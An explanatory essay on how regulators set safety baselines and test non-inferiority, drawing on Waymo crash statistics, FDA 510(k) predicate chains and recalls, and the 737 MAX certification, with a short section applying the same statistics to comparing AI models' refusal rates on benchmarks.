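An applicant who can choose among several baselines has a reason to choose the easiest one to meet. If four older products cause 3, 4, 5 and 8 injuries per million uses, the standard is effectively 8, and the three safer products don't affect the decision.

Chance can loosen the standard further. Suppose all four products are equally safe and each is expected to cause 8 injuries in a trial. The actual counts will vary, and the highest of the four will be about 11 on average. An applicant who picks that product gets a baseline more than a third above the true rate without misreporting anything.

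Regulators differ in how much control they give the company over the baseline. The FDA lets the company propose a predicate and checks whether it is eligible. The railway regulation makes the company responsible for assessing risk and prevents the independent assessor from imposing one of the three methods. But the company must record which method it used for each hazard, and the assessor checks whether it applied the method properly. In the UK, the minister writes the principles after consulting representatives of business, road users and road safety groups, so a manufacturer can't decide to be judged against the average driver.

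Even when the law sets the baseline, somebody has to choose a number for "careful". Waymo controls the strictness of its own test by setting the model driver's response time, which is much like choosing a percentile of human drivers. Its model driver reacts faster to hazards involving pedestrians or cyclists than to those involving other vehicles, so the test is stricter where people have less protection. That choice is sensible, but the company made it, and a less scrupulous developer could pass more easily by slowing the model driver down.

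The best protection is for the regulator to fix the baseline before anyone has seen the results. But the regulator usually knows less about the product than the applicant does, and may choose a baseline that suits an unusual design badly. A reasonable compromise is to let the applicant propose the baseline, but require results against every other plausible one. The regulator can then at least see whether the verdict depends on the baseline, as it did for the hypothetical robotaxi.

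### When risk moves from one group to another

A new system can match or beat the baseline overall and still make some people less safe. In another invented example, a city replaces its human-driven cars with robotaxis, and serious injuries per year change as follows.

| Group | Human-driven cars | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Car occupants | 60 | 30 |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | 40 | 60 |
| Total | 100 | 90 |

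A test based on total serious injuries would admit the robotaxis, which is defensible because ten fewer people are seriously hurt each year. But injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rise by half. Many of these people may never use the service, and most of those who benefit from the change do not bear its risks.

A rule that no group may end up worse off would protect pedestrians, but it could also keep out a system that reduces injuries overall. The rule might push the developer to fix how its cars respond to pedestrians, which would be better than either rejecting the system or approving it as it is. If a fix isn't possible, the regulator has to decide how much extra risk to one group is acceptable in return for a larger benefit to another, and measurements of average safety can't settle that.

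The UK government has tried to limit how much automated vehicles may increase the risk to any one group of road users. PACTS (2024), a transport safety body that advises Parliament, traces this limit to notes published alongside the Bill, which promised a principle on equality and fairness so that automated vehicles would not harm vulnerable road users. The draft principle now requires vehicles to avoid "any disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users". The government's explanation of the draft goes further, stating that the overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. A 50 per cent rise in pedestrian injuries would conflict with both statements. A 2 per cent rise might be compatible with the principle, which is what the minister would apply, but not with the explanation.

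Large fleets can report results by type of road user. The consultation paper cites Waymo figures showing 92 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers would have had, and 82 per cent fewer for both cyclists and motorcyclists. Being outside the car may also affect how people see the baseline. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* cites a 2018 study in which pedestrians and cyclists, who suffer disproportionately from drivers' mistakes, viewed automated vehicles more favourably than regular drivers did.

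### A checklist for a proposed baseline

1. **Definition.** Does the applicant specify the product or people, the place, the period and the events it counts? Does it count the same events for the new system?
2. **Acceptability.** Is the baseline's safety record acceptable, and would a regulator approve it today?
3. **Similarity.** Does the baseline do the same job in the same conditions? How has the applicant dealt with hazards that only the new system has?
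4. **Choice.** Who chose the baseline, and had they already seen the results? Would another plausible baseline change the verdict?
5. **Total use.** Will people use the new system more than whatever it replaces, and could total harm rise as a result?
6. **Distribution.** Does any group face more risk than before, and did the applicant report results for that group separately?

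## Proving with data that a new system is at least as safe

Once the baseline is fixed, the applicant has to show that the new system's rate of harm, N, is no higher than the baseline's rate, B, plus the margin, m. The applicant can only estimate N and B from data. A common mistake is to conclude that the systems are equally safe because the difference between the two estimates is not statistically significant.

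### Why "no significant difference" does not show equivalence

An ordinary significance test assumes that the two systems are the same and rejects that assumption only if the data would be surprising under it. A small study seldom produces such data, so it will usually miss even a large difference. If applicants could pass by finding no significant difference, they would have an incentive to collect as little data as possible.

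*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared driverless Waymo cars with human drivers in the same metropolitan areas. The study came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. Waymo's rate of crashes with cyclists was 1.19 times the human rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. But Waymo had only three such crashes, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio ran from 0.38 to 3.69. The data are therefore compatible with Waymo cars colliding with cyclists less than half as often as human drivers do, or nearly four times as often.

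### The non-inferiority test

A non-inferiority test reverses the starting assumption. The applicant has to overturn the hypothesis that the new system is worse by at least the margin:

- Null hypothesis: N − B ≥ m
- Alternative hypothesis: N − B < m

The applicant first fixes the margin, the confidence level and the amount of data to collect. After the trial, the applicant calculates an upper confidence limit for N − B, and the system passes if that limit is below m. If the new system has x₁ harmful events in n₁ million miles and the baseline has x₀ in n₀ million, the limit is approximately

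(x₁/n₁ − x₀/n₀) + 1.645 × √(x₁/n₁² + x₀/n₀²).

The factor 1.645 makes this a one-sided 5 per cent test, so a system that is worse by exactly the margin has a 5 per cent chance of passing. With fewer than about 20 events, the approximation is poor and exact methods are better.

The invented baseline is again 4 injuries per million miles, measured so precisely that its own error is negligible, and the margin is 1. The new system passes if the upper limit on its rate is below 5. Under this test, more data help a good product. With 8 injuries in 2 million miles, the limit is about 7.2, so the system fails. With 160 injuries in 40 million miles, the rate is the same but the limit falls to about 4.5, so the system passes.

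A margin can also be a ratio. The table applies an invented margin of 10 per cent to three of the IIHS results, so a ratio passes if the top of its interval is below 1.10. (Using a two-sided 95 per cent interval makes this slightly stricter than the test above.)

| Type of crash | Waymo's rate divided by the human rate | 95 per cent interval | Significant difference? | Non-inferior? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
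| All crashes serious enough to report to police | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 | Yes, Waymo is lower | Yes |
| Rear-ended by another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 | No | Yes |
| Collision with a cyclist | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 | No | Not shown |

The second and third results both show no significant difference, but only the second is evidence of equivalent safety. The third is inconclusive, which counts as a failure because the applicant bears the burden of proof.

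Statistics cannot determine how large the margin should be. For a fleet that drives 100 million miles a year, a margin of one injury per million miles permits up to 100 extra injuries a year, and someone has to decide whether that is acceptable. They should decide before seeing the results, because afterward they could always choose a margin wide enough for the system to pass. Even if the margin stays the same, the losses it permits can add up over successive approvals to a much larger loss of safety.

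### Fatal crashes and the rule of three

Deaths are so rare per mile that a trial may record none. If they occur independently at a rate of r per mile, the chance of none in n miles is e^(−rn). The 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Under the statistical rule of three, if a fleet drives n miles without a death, we can be 95% confident that its death rate is no higher than 3/n per mile. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. To show a rate no higher than 1.1 per 100 million, a fleet needs to drive 3 ÷ 0.000000011, or about 273 million, miles without a death. In *Perspective on Waymo's Safety Progress*, Phil Koopman, an emeritus engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, does the same calculation with a human rate of one death per 100 million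 miles and gets 300 million miles.

A single death raises the required distance from 273 million miles to about 431 million, and two raise it to about 572 million. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers has only a 5 per cent chance of covering 273 million miles without a death, compared with about 74 per cent for a fleet with a tenth of the human death rate.

The best-known statement of the problem is *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a US research institute. Zipper (2026), in *We Still Don’t Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, quotes their conclusion that demonstrating safety would take "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles". The range is wide because the distance depends on how much safer the new system is. With the test above and an 80 per cent chance of success, showing that a fleet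 is safer than human drivers takes about 13 billion miles if its true death rate is 20 per cent lower than theirs, and about 220 billion miles if it is 5 per cent lower.

### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

In 2016, even the shortest of these distances was far beyond any test fleet. Waymo now reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

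| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82 per cent fewer |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95 per cent fewer |

The benchmark comes from police crash records and mileage data for passenger vehicles in the same areas, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts tend to have more crashes. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the 32 per cent of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. Without the adjustment for unreported crashes, the benchmark would be about 2.6, and Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74 per cent below it.

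Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes, and the two totals differ because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles. A company that divides its own crashes by its own miles gets a rate per vehicle, which it should compare with the 3.3. The hypothetical robotaxi comparison uses a rate of 2.1 crashes for average drivers, which makes them look safer than they are.

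Waymo calculates 95 per cent intervals with exact methods for counts. Its published figures imply about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024. If the human benchmark is treated as exact, the interval for Waymo's rate is roughly 0.58 to 0.78 injury crashes per million miles, or 79 to 85 per cent below the human rate. For serious injuries and deaths, the counts are about 3 for Waymo and 58 for human drivers, so the reduction could be anywhere from 85 to 99 per cent. Both results would pass a non-inferiority test with a margin of zero.

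The intervals account only for chance, not for errors in the benchmark, which can be larger. For San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study is 1.27. The correction for unreported crashes accounts for part of the gap. IIHS also used the whole urban area, including Oakland, and did not give more weight to the streets where Waymo operates.

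Despite these differences, the IIHS study supports the overall result. Teoh and colleagues read the crash narratives that companies had filed with NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68 per cent fewer reportable crashes than human drivers and 81 per cent fewer with injuries. The judgements were subjective, but the researchers counted doubtful cases against Waymo.

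#### Deaths are still too few to judge

Waymo acknowledges that it has driven too few miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths, and it does not report deaths separately. Its total mileage is almost exactly the 273 million miles that the rule of three requires, but the rule assumes no deaths. Zipper reports that by January 2026, Waymo cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they were not directly responsible for either.

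Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told Zipper that Waymo's death rate per mile is higher than that of average American drivers, who have one death about every 80 million miles. But his comparison mixes two kinds of rate, fatal crashes per mile for Waymo and deaths per mile for all vehicles. In the IIHS data, human-driven vehicles were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on non-freeway roads in Waymo's areas, compared with about 1.6 for Waymo. Neither comparison is strong evidence, because Waymo's rate is based on two fatal crashes, which give an interval from about 0.2 to 5.7 per 100 million miles. Koopman estimates that a clear answer will take around 2 billion miles.

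#### What critics say about the rest

Critics have three main objections to the injury figures. One is that about half of the driverless Waymos in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so fewer people could be hurt. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by the same 82 per cent. That is a good reply, but it doesn't show how much of the fall in injuries comes from cars being empty.

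Another objection is that Waymo controls the data. Henry Liu, who directs the Mcity vehicle research centre at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis. The IIHS study has since provided an independent one, but it relies on Waymo's crash reports and mileage. No other robotaxi company publishes enough mileage for such a study. For those companies, researchers can compare only the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does, which does not measure how often their cars crash.

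The count may also leave out crashes that a robotaxi helps cause without being hit. Waymo excludes these because police data on human drivers exclude them too. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV that tried to drive around a Waymo on a freeway and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. If driverless cars cause such crashes more often than people do, a comparison limited to vehicles that were hit won't show the difference.

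Critics can also make errors with small numbers. In July 2026, researchers at Hunter College and the non-profit Open Plans reported that Waymo's rate of serious crashes was 1.5 times that of New York's for-hire cars, a figure based on three Waymo crashes. According to an editor's note on *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* (Nessen, 2026), the researchers retracted the safety analysis because of discrepancies in the city's data and definitions. Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?* now describes Waymo's record as encouraging but calls for more miles in more conditions and a comparison with professional drivers.

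### Two AI models on one benchmark

The same test works for AI models. Here a benchmark is a fixed set of test items, and the score could be the share of dangerous requests that a model refuses. A developer wants to show that a new model's score is no more than m below the old one's. If both models truly score p, the number of independent items each needs is

n = 2p(1 − p)(1.645 + 0.84)²/m².

The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so a new model exactly as good as the old one passes 80 per cent of the time. Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. Near a score of 50 per cent, a 5-point margin requires about 1,240 items per model and a 2-point margin about 7,700.

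A developer with only 300 items could see the score fall from 50 to 44 per cent and truthfully report no significant difference. The non-inferiority test would show that the data cannot rule out a drop of almost 13 points. Published comparisons often have this weakness. *evalci* (2026) warns that a 2-point gap on a benchmark of a few thousand items is often within the noise. In one public comparison of several models, it found that a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not significant.

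Giving both models the same questions reduces the number of questions needed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends doing this and analysing the difference between the models on each question. The number required then depends on how often exactly one model answers correctly. If that happens on 20 per cent of questions, a 5-point margin requires about 500 questions and a 2-point margin about 3,100.

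These figures assume that the items are independent. Ten paraphrases of one question may add little more information than the question alone, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats each question and its paraphrases as a unit. It also sets its equivalence bounds in advance and compares two samples from the same model to check that the method finds no difference where none exists. The paper cites Messing, who found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60 per cent too small. If that error came entirely from overlooked variation between items, a developer would need roughly three to six times as many items.

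The margin has to suit the score. A five-point margin may be reasonable when scores are near 50 per cent, but if the old model fails to refuse 1 per cent of dangerous requests, the same margin allows the new one to fail on 6 per cent. A margin of half a point would be more sensible and require about 4,900 items per model. Even then, the result covers only requests like those in the benchmark.

### Trading one hazard against another

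The weight given to each kind of harm can determine whether a new system passes a test of overall safety. For example, human drivers might cause 100 minor injuries and 1 death over some distance, while a new system causes 60 minor injuries and 1.5 deaths. If a death counts as much as 50 minor injuries, the human total is 150 and the new system's is 135, so the system is safer. If a death counts as much as 100, the totals are 200 and 210, so the system is less safe. The result changes at a weight of 80. Data from more miles would make the injury and death rates more precise but would not help regulators choose the weight.

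A safety comparison gives no weight to harms that nobody counts. Yarin and Anand, who both worked on safety at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* (2026) that a ride can go badly wrong for passengers or bystanders without a crash.

A regulator can avoid some of these choices by judging each hazard separately, as the EU railway method does, but separate statistical tests make approval much harder. With five independent tests at 80 per cent power, a system that is exactly as safe as the baseline on every hazard passes all five only a third of the time. Letting the applicant choose the best of five results is far too lenient, because a system that is worse than the baseline by the full margin on all five hazards would have a 23 per cent chance of passing at least one test.

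Some failures also seem unacceptable even if total harm falls. In December 2025 Waymo issued a recall because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. Koopman expects the public to compare robotaxis with human drivers incident by incident. He considers that comparison valid but rejects comparing net totals. His position is too strong if it means ignoring a large fall in injuries. But a regulator can credit that fall and still require cars to stop for school buses, since the developer can fix the software without giving up the other gains.

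### Different conditions and changing software

A new system can look safer just because it works in easier conditions. Suppose human drivers have 0.5 deaths per 100 million miles on slow roads and 2 on fast ones, and drive the same number of miles on each, so their average is 1.25. A robotaxi that uses only slow roads and matches human drivers there has a rate of 0.5, which looks 60 per cent safer. Weighting the human rates by where the robotaxi drives corrects this, because the human baseline then also becomes 0.5.

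Waymo adjusted its comparison with human drivers for location, but could not adjust for time of day because the human mileage data are annual averages. The cities where it operates also get little snow, so the results do not show how its cars would drive in a northern winter.

Proving safety with data is harder for software because the product can change during the trial. Waymo pools miles from all its releases. Koopman told Zipper that companies should "reset the odometer" after major updates, since an update could make the cars much more dangerous. How practical a reset is depends on which harm is being measured.

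| Harm | Human rate per million miles | Miles without such an event needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Injury crash | 3.77 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.21 | 14 million |
| Death (national rate) | 0.011 | 273 million |

Restarting the mileage count with each major release is feasible for injury crashes. Human drivers would be expected to have about 7.5 injury crashes in 2 million miles, so two or fewer would be enough to conclude with 95 per cent confidence that a release has a lower rate. A release as safe as Waymo's average would pass this test about 85 per cent of the time. Waymo drives millions of miles a week, so it could run the test soon after each major release. The results would come too late to protect people from a bad release in its first days, and they would provide almost no evidence about deaths.

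Counting miles also assumes that events are independent. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, many Waymo vehicles stopped at once and blocked major intersections. For a hazard like this, the useful sample size is the number of power cuts the fleet has been through, however many miles it has driven.

### When engineering argument must replace counting

The minimum exposure an applicant must show without an event is 3 divided by the highest acceptable rate of harm. To show that a disaster happens less than once in 1,000 years of operation, for instance, an applicant would need 3,000 system-years without one. Counting events cannot support the claim if the applicant can't collect that much exposure before the decision, with the version to be approved and in the conditions where people will use it. And if a single event would be intolerable, nobody should run a trial that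 might cause it.

An engineering argument breaks the rare event into steps that are common enough to test. Consider a car with two braking systems, each allowed to fail once in 10,000 uses. If the failures are independent, both systems fail together once in 100 million uses. Proving that directly would take 300 million uses without a double failure, but showing that each system is reliable enough takes only 30,000 uses without a failure. Engineers must also show that the failures are independent. If just one failure in 100 has a cause that disables both systems, such as a shared power supply, the double failure happens about once in a million uses. Testing each system separately will not reveal shared causes, so engineers have to look for them in the design.

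Driving software has no such simple structure, so developers test how it behaves in dangerous situations. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its system avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. This method provides some evidence about deaths long before the fleet has driven enough miles to measure the death rate directly, but only for the kinds of crashes that human drivers have.

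Tests by an outside body can also find failures that a developer did not expect. In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. It had 6 of the 14 driving skills they tested for and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as an average human driver. They also found previously unknown dangerous scenarios. A result this bad is enough to show, without testing on public roads, that a system is less safe than an average human driver. A good result is harder to interpret because it depends on whether the testers chose the right scenarios.

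For that reason, developers usually start a new type of automated vehicle on a small scale and expand if nothing surprising happens, as *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes. Developers have to justify the first cars with an engineering argument. Injury counts can show within a few million miles whether that argument was badly wrong about ordinary crashes, but the argument may remain the main evidence on the rarest harms for years.

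## How baselines drift and what limits the drift

A non-inferiority test compares one new product with one baseline. Once the new product is on the market, it can often serve as the baseline for the next one. After enough steps, a regulator may have accepted a product that it would have refused in a direct comparison with the first.

Baselines drift in four ways. Small losses of safety, each within the allowed margin, can accumulate. A chain of approvals can lead to uses nobody had in mind at the start. Products with known defects can remain eligible as baselines. A baseline can also stay the same while the rest of the field gets safer, leaving "equivalent" products less safe than the others. A remedy for one kind of drift can make another worse.

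### Small losses that add up

If a regulator allows each new product to be up to 10 per cent riskier than the one before, and every manufacturer uses the full allowance, the risk after ten generations is 1.1¹⁰ (about 2.6) times the original, even though no reviewer has accepted an increase of more than 10 per cent.

Drug-trial statisticians call this biocreep. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* (Gladstone and Vach, 2014) describes a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the comparison for the next round of trials. This worried members of the US Congress, who prompted a federal study of how the FDA used non-inferiority trials between 2002 and 2009.

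The figure of 2.6 is a worst case. A product that is worse by the full margin has a 5 per cent chance of passing a properly run test, so ten such products in a row are extremely unlikely. Smaller losses of safety are harder to stop. If a trial has 80 per cent power, a product that is worse by half the margin passes about a third of the time, and a company that fails can often adjust the product and try again. Ten successive 5 per cent increases in risk would raise the total risk by 63 per cent.

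Some new products are also better than the old ones, and those gains offset the losses. Whether safety falls on average therefore depends on what companies submit. Gladstone and Vach took the margins and sample sizes of 174 real trials and simulated each trial 10,000 times. If half of all treatments entering the trials were worse than their comparators, 36 per cent of those that passed would be worse. If 69 per cent were worse at the start, 52 per cent of those that passed would be worse. The starting percentages are assumptions, so the study measures how well the margins filter out inferior treatments. It doesn't show that medicine has got worse.

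Many of those margins were wide. In trials that counted successes and failures, the existing treatment succeeded in 82 per cent of patients on average, and the median margin was 10 percentage points. At that success rate, a 10-point margin would allow failures to rise from 18 to 28 per cent. A review of cardiology trials, *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins*, found studies of stents and heart valves with relative margins above 1.5. Three successive increases of that size would more than triple the failure rate.

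Poorly run trials weaken the filter further. When patients switch to the other group's treatment, the two groups look more alike. According to *Non-adherence in non-inferiority trials*, if 10 per cent of patients switch, the chance of wrongly declaring non-inferiority can rise from 2.5 per cent to between 8 and 10 per cent.

Drug trials at least produce a number that someone could track from one generation of drugs to the next. The 510(k) route has no general margin and involves little clinical data, so a small loss of safety between a device and its predicate would often go unmeasured.

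### Chains that stretch the scope

A series of small steps can also change what a product is or what it is for. In *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, Lefkovich and Rothenberg (2023) use "predicate creep" to mean repeated clearances in which each device differs slightly from its predicate in technology or in the part of the body it treats.

Researchers traced the ancestry of the da Vinci Si, a surgical robot that the FDA cleared in 2009, to 50 devices. These fell under 15 FDA product codes, which group devices with the same intended use and technology. The codes included those for operating tables, retractors and surgical gauze, and the oldest device was a 1981 system for freezing tissue. The robot's developers had combined features of several familiar kinds of device into a new one.

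Looking for changes of product code is a quick way to find the links in a chain that deserve closer study. Such a change doesn't show that the resulting device is unsafe, and surgeons may well be better off with the robot than with the older tools. The worry is that nobody has tested the combination properly. Lefkovich and Rothenberg cite earlier work on the ancestry of surgical robots, which found clinical data for only 7.3 per cent of the clearances and no supporting data for 27.9 per cent.

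Surgical mesh is a clearer case of harm. Mersilene mesh, developed to repair hernias, became the predicate for the ProteGen sling, which surgeons used in the pelvic floor. *Recent advances in pelvic floor repair* explains that nobody had tested Mersilene there. ProteGen then became the predicate for other pelvic meshes, so they too relied on experience from a different part of the body. In 1999 the FDA advised companies to report how much tension and pressure a new mesh could bear before it failed, but did not ask for fatigue tests, which measure how well a material withstands repeated strain. Researchers then knew too little about the mechanical properties of the pelvic floor to say which tests would have been enough.

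The best-known hip case is DePuy's ASR XL implant, which the FDA cleared in 2008. RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013) describes how the company matched the implant's surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball to earlier devices. No earlier device had combined all three features, and nobody ran a clinical trial of the combination. The researchers who studied the case call this way of matching features a "split predicate", though the FDA reserves that term for predicates with different intended uses.

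*A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (University of California, San Francisco, 2013) reports that the rate of repeat surgery for metal-on-metal hips was often at least four times the rate for traditional ones. Australia's national register of joint replacements showed a high rate of repeat surgery for one implant, DePuy's ASR, after nine months, and the rate later became much worse. DePuy eventually recalled the implant.

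### Defective products that remain eligible

In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ASR XL back through 95 devices. The chain ended with three metal-on-metal hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before 2008 because patients needed repeat surgery much more often than with other hips.

DePuy did not need those three hips to get its clearance because, as Shapiro points out, a 1990 law ended the requirement to trace every chain back to 1976. But that also meant the company did not have to explain why a design with such a poor history would work better this time.

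A recalled device usually stays eligible as a predicate because companies start almost all recalls themselves, and only removal by the FDA or an adverse court finding disqualifies a device. A dangerous product can therefore remain available as a baseline if its maker withdraws it promptly, but not if the maker resists until the FDA removes it.

In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* (2018), Zargar and Carr show how far one design can spread. For the 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared from 2013 to 2015, they traced predicates as far back as public records allowed. The typical mesh cited only one predicate but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 74 meshes that named a predicate, 52 led back to products sold before 1976, and the records for the other 22 ran out. Zargar and Carr report that 97 per cent of the devices in the network descended from six early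 meshes, but this figure appears to add up the descendants of each early mesh, so it may count some devices more than once.

Three of the ancestors were later recalled because flaws in their design or materials had caused serious and irreversible harm. The recalls came three to five years after the recalled meshes went on sale, by which time other manufacturers could already have used them as predicates. Twelve of the 74 new meshes, or 16 per cent, descended from at least one of the three. A new mesh may not have its ancestor's flaw, because its manufacturer may have changed the material or the design, but outsiders can rarely check this from public records. None of the 11 meshes with more than 100 descendants had any public clinical data.

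#### Two large studies of recalls

The strongest statistical evidence comes from two studies that the medical journal JAMA published in January 2023. In *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations*, Kadakia and colleagues (2023) found 156 devices cleared through 510(k) that had Class I recalls from 2017 to 2021. Class I is the FDA's most serious kind of recall and indicates a high probability of injury or death. They could identify predicates for 127 of the devices, and 56 of those 127 devices (44.1 per cent) had a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

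Of the 156 recalled devices, 104 had served as predicates for 265 later devices. Devices with a recalled predicate were 6.4 times as likely as matched controls to have a Class I recall (95 per cent confidence interval 3.59 to 11.40).

Alexander Everhart and colleagues analysed a much larger sample of 35,176 devices cleared between 2003 and 2018. About 11 per cent (4,007) later had a Class I recall or a less serious Class II recall. The University of Minnesota's *Certain 510(k) medical device characteristics are associated with recalls* reports that devices that cited three or more predicates with ongoing recalls were about 81 per cent more likely to be recalled than devices that cited no such predicates. If the usual risk is 11 per cent, theirs would be about 20 per cent. Devices that cited several predicates, or newer ones, also had a higher risk of recall.

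The larger study suggests that a ban on recalled predicates could have only a limited effect. Schmitt (2023), in *Expert*, reports that only 6.1 per cent of the recalled devices had cited a recalled predicate. That is about 244 devices, so even if the predicate had caused every one of those recalls, the ban would not have prevented about 94 per cent of recalls. Kadakia and colleagues found a far higher share among the most serious recalls, though the two studies probably also differ in which predicate recalls they counted.

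### What recall data cannot prove

A recall is a decision by a company or a regulator, and it can range from a correction to removal from the market. Eric Henry, an adviser at the law firm King & Spalding, told Schmitt that companies correct their products all the time and that researchers should worry only about Class I recalls. He argued that even in those cases, the predicate may have been sound when the new device's manufacturer cited it, and a later change may have caused the recall.

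Henry advises manufacturers, but his objection is fair. A recalled device and its predicate are usually the same kind of product, so a risky kind of product will have more recalls whether or not anyone copies a flaw. The same company also often makes both. If its quality control is poor, both may fail, and if it looks unusually hard for faults, both may be recalled for faults that a less careful company would have missed. Matching the controls reduces this problem but can't remove it.

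The studies also don't count patients or injuries. To show that safety had drifted, researchers would need the rate of harm for each generation of a device, measured the same way. And researchers can't tell from these studies what would have happened without the recalled predicate. The manufacturer might have cited a different one and sold the same product.

Recalls are also common among devices that never relied on a predicate. *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* (Craven, 2026) describes an August 2026 JAMA study by Maryam Mooghali and colleagues of 193 high-risk treatment devices that received FDA premarket approval between 2014 and 2023. By July 2025, 68 of them (35.2 per cent) had had a serious recall and 20 a Class I recall.

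The 35 per cent figure for premarket approval and the 11 per cent figure for 510(k) are not directly comparable, because the first applies to high-risk devices, nearly three-quarters of them implants, and the second covers mainly moderate-risk products. But the 35 per cent figure does show that direct evidence of safety often misses serious faults. Almost 72 per cent of the recalls had causes that existed before approval. The main studies behind the approvals followed patients for a median of six to nine months, while the median recall came 2.6 years after approval. A clinical trial of that length might have caught the problems with the ASR hip, which showed up after nine months, but not those of an implant that starts to fail in its third year.

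### Baselines that stand still

An unchanging baseline can also weaken a standard. If the typical product becomes 3 per cent safer each year, after 20 years a new product that matches the original baseline is 1.8 times as risky as a typical one.

New aircraft designs are largely protected from this because they must meet recent rules. Modified versions of older aircraft fall under the "changed product rule", 14 CFR 21.101. The parts that the manufacturer changes, and any parts those changes affect, must normally meet the rules in force at the time of the application. The manufacturer can use older rules if the change is not significant, if the part is unaffected, or if the newest rule would be impractical or add little to safety.

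Boeing used this route for the 737 MAX. The FAA certified the first 737 in 1967 and amended that certificate for each later model. It approved the first MAX in March 2017 under a mixture of rules dating from 1967 to 2012, the year Boeing applied. Earlier approvals serve as a baseline for everything that stays the same, although amending a certificate is not strictly an equivalence finding.

Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Much of the attention afterwards went to MCAS, software that pushes the nose down when the aircraft seems close to stalling. The FAA convened the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel of experts from its own staff, NASA and nine other aviation authorities, to examine how it had certified the flight controls. The panel's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) concluded that the FAA and Boeing had followed the changed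 product rule, and that the rule worked for individual changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect, how systems interact or how pilots respond. Some newer requirements and methods on those subjects already existed, but the FAA had applied them only partly or not at all.

MCAS itself had drifted during development. Boeing designed it for tight turns at high speed and later adapted it for low speed. The panel's chair, Christopher Hart, wrote that it had gone from "a relatively benign system to a much more aggressive system", and asked whether poor communication had kept people from examining the consequences.

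#### Would a new certificate have helped?

A second review was more favourable to the amended certificate. The US Secretary of Transportation appointed five aviation experts, who published the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (2020). They asked nearly everyone they interviewed whether certifying the MAX as a new type would have led to closer scrutiny or a safer aircraft, and the experts they spoke to consistently said no. A new certificate would have required Boeing to recertify the unchanged parts, but MCAS was new to the 737, so it fell within the certification review either way.

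That is a strong argument about MCAS, though many of the interviewees worked for the FAA, Boeing or the wider industry, and the committee described its approach as collaborative, not investigative. The argument is less convincing about the aircraft as a whole, because the committee itself found that nobody had been required to assess the risk of the complete system in operation. It also wanted the FAA to pay more attention to how several changes combine over time.

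The committee also described MCAS as an extension of a system with 200 million flight hours of safe operation. Those hours are good evidence of how the older system performed, but they provide little evidence about a function Boeing added later. The service record behind the 787 flap lever finding was more relevant because it came from similar layouts.

### Replacing the 510(k) route

In 2011 the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the US government, reviewed the 510(k) process at the FDA's request. It concluded that equivalence to a predicate was not enough to show that a device is safe and effective, and recommended replacing the process.

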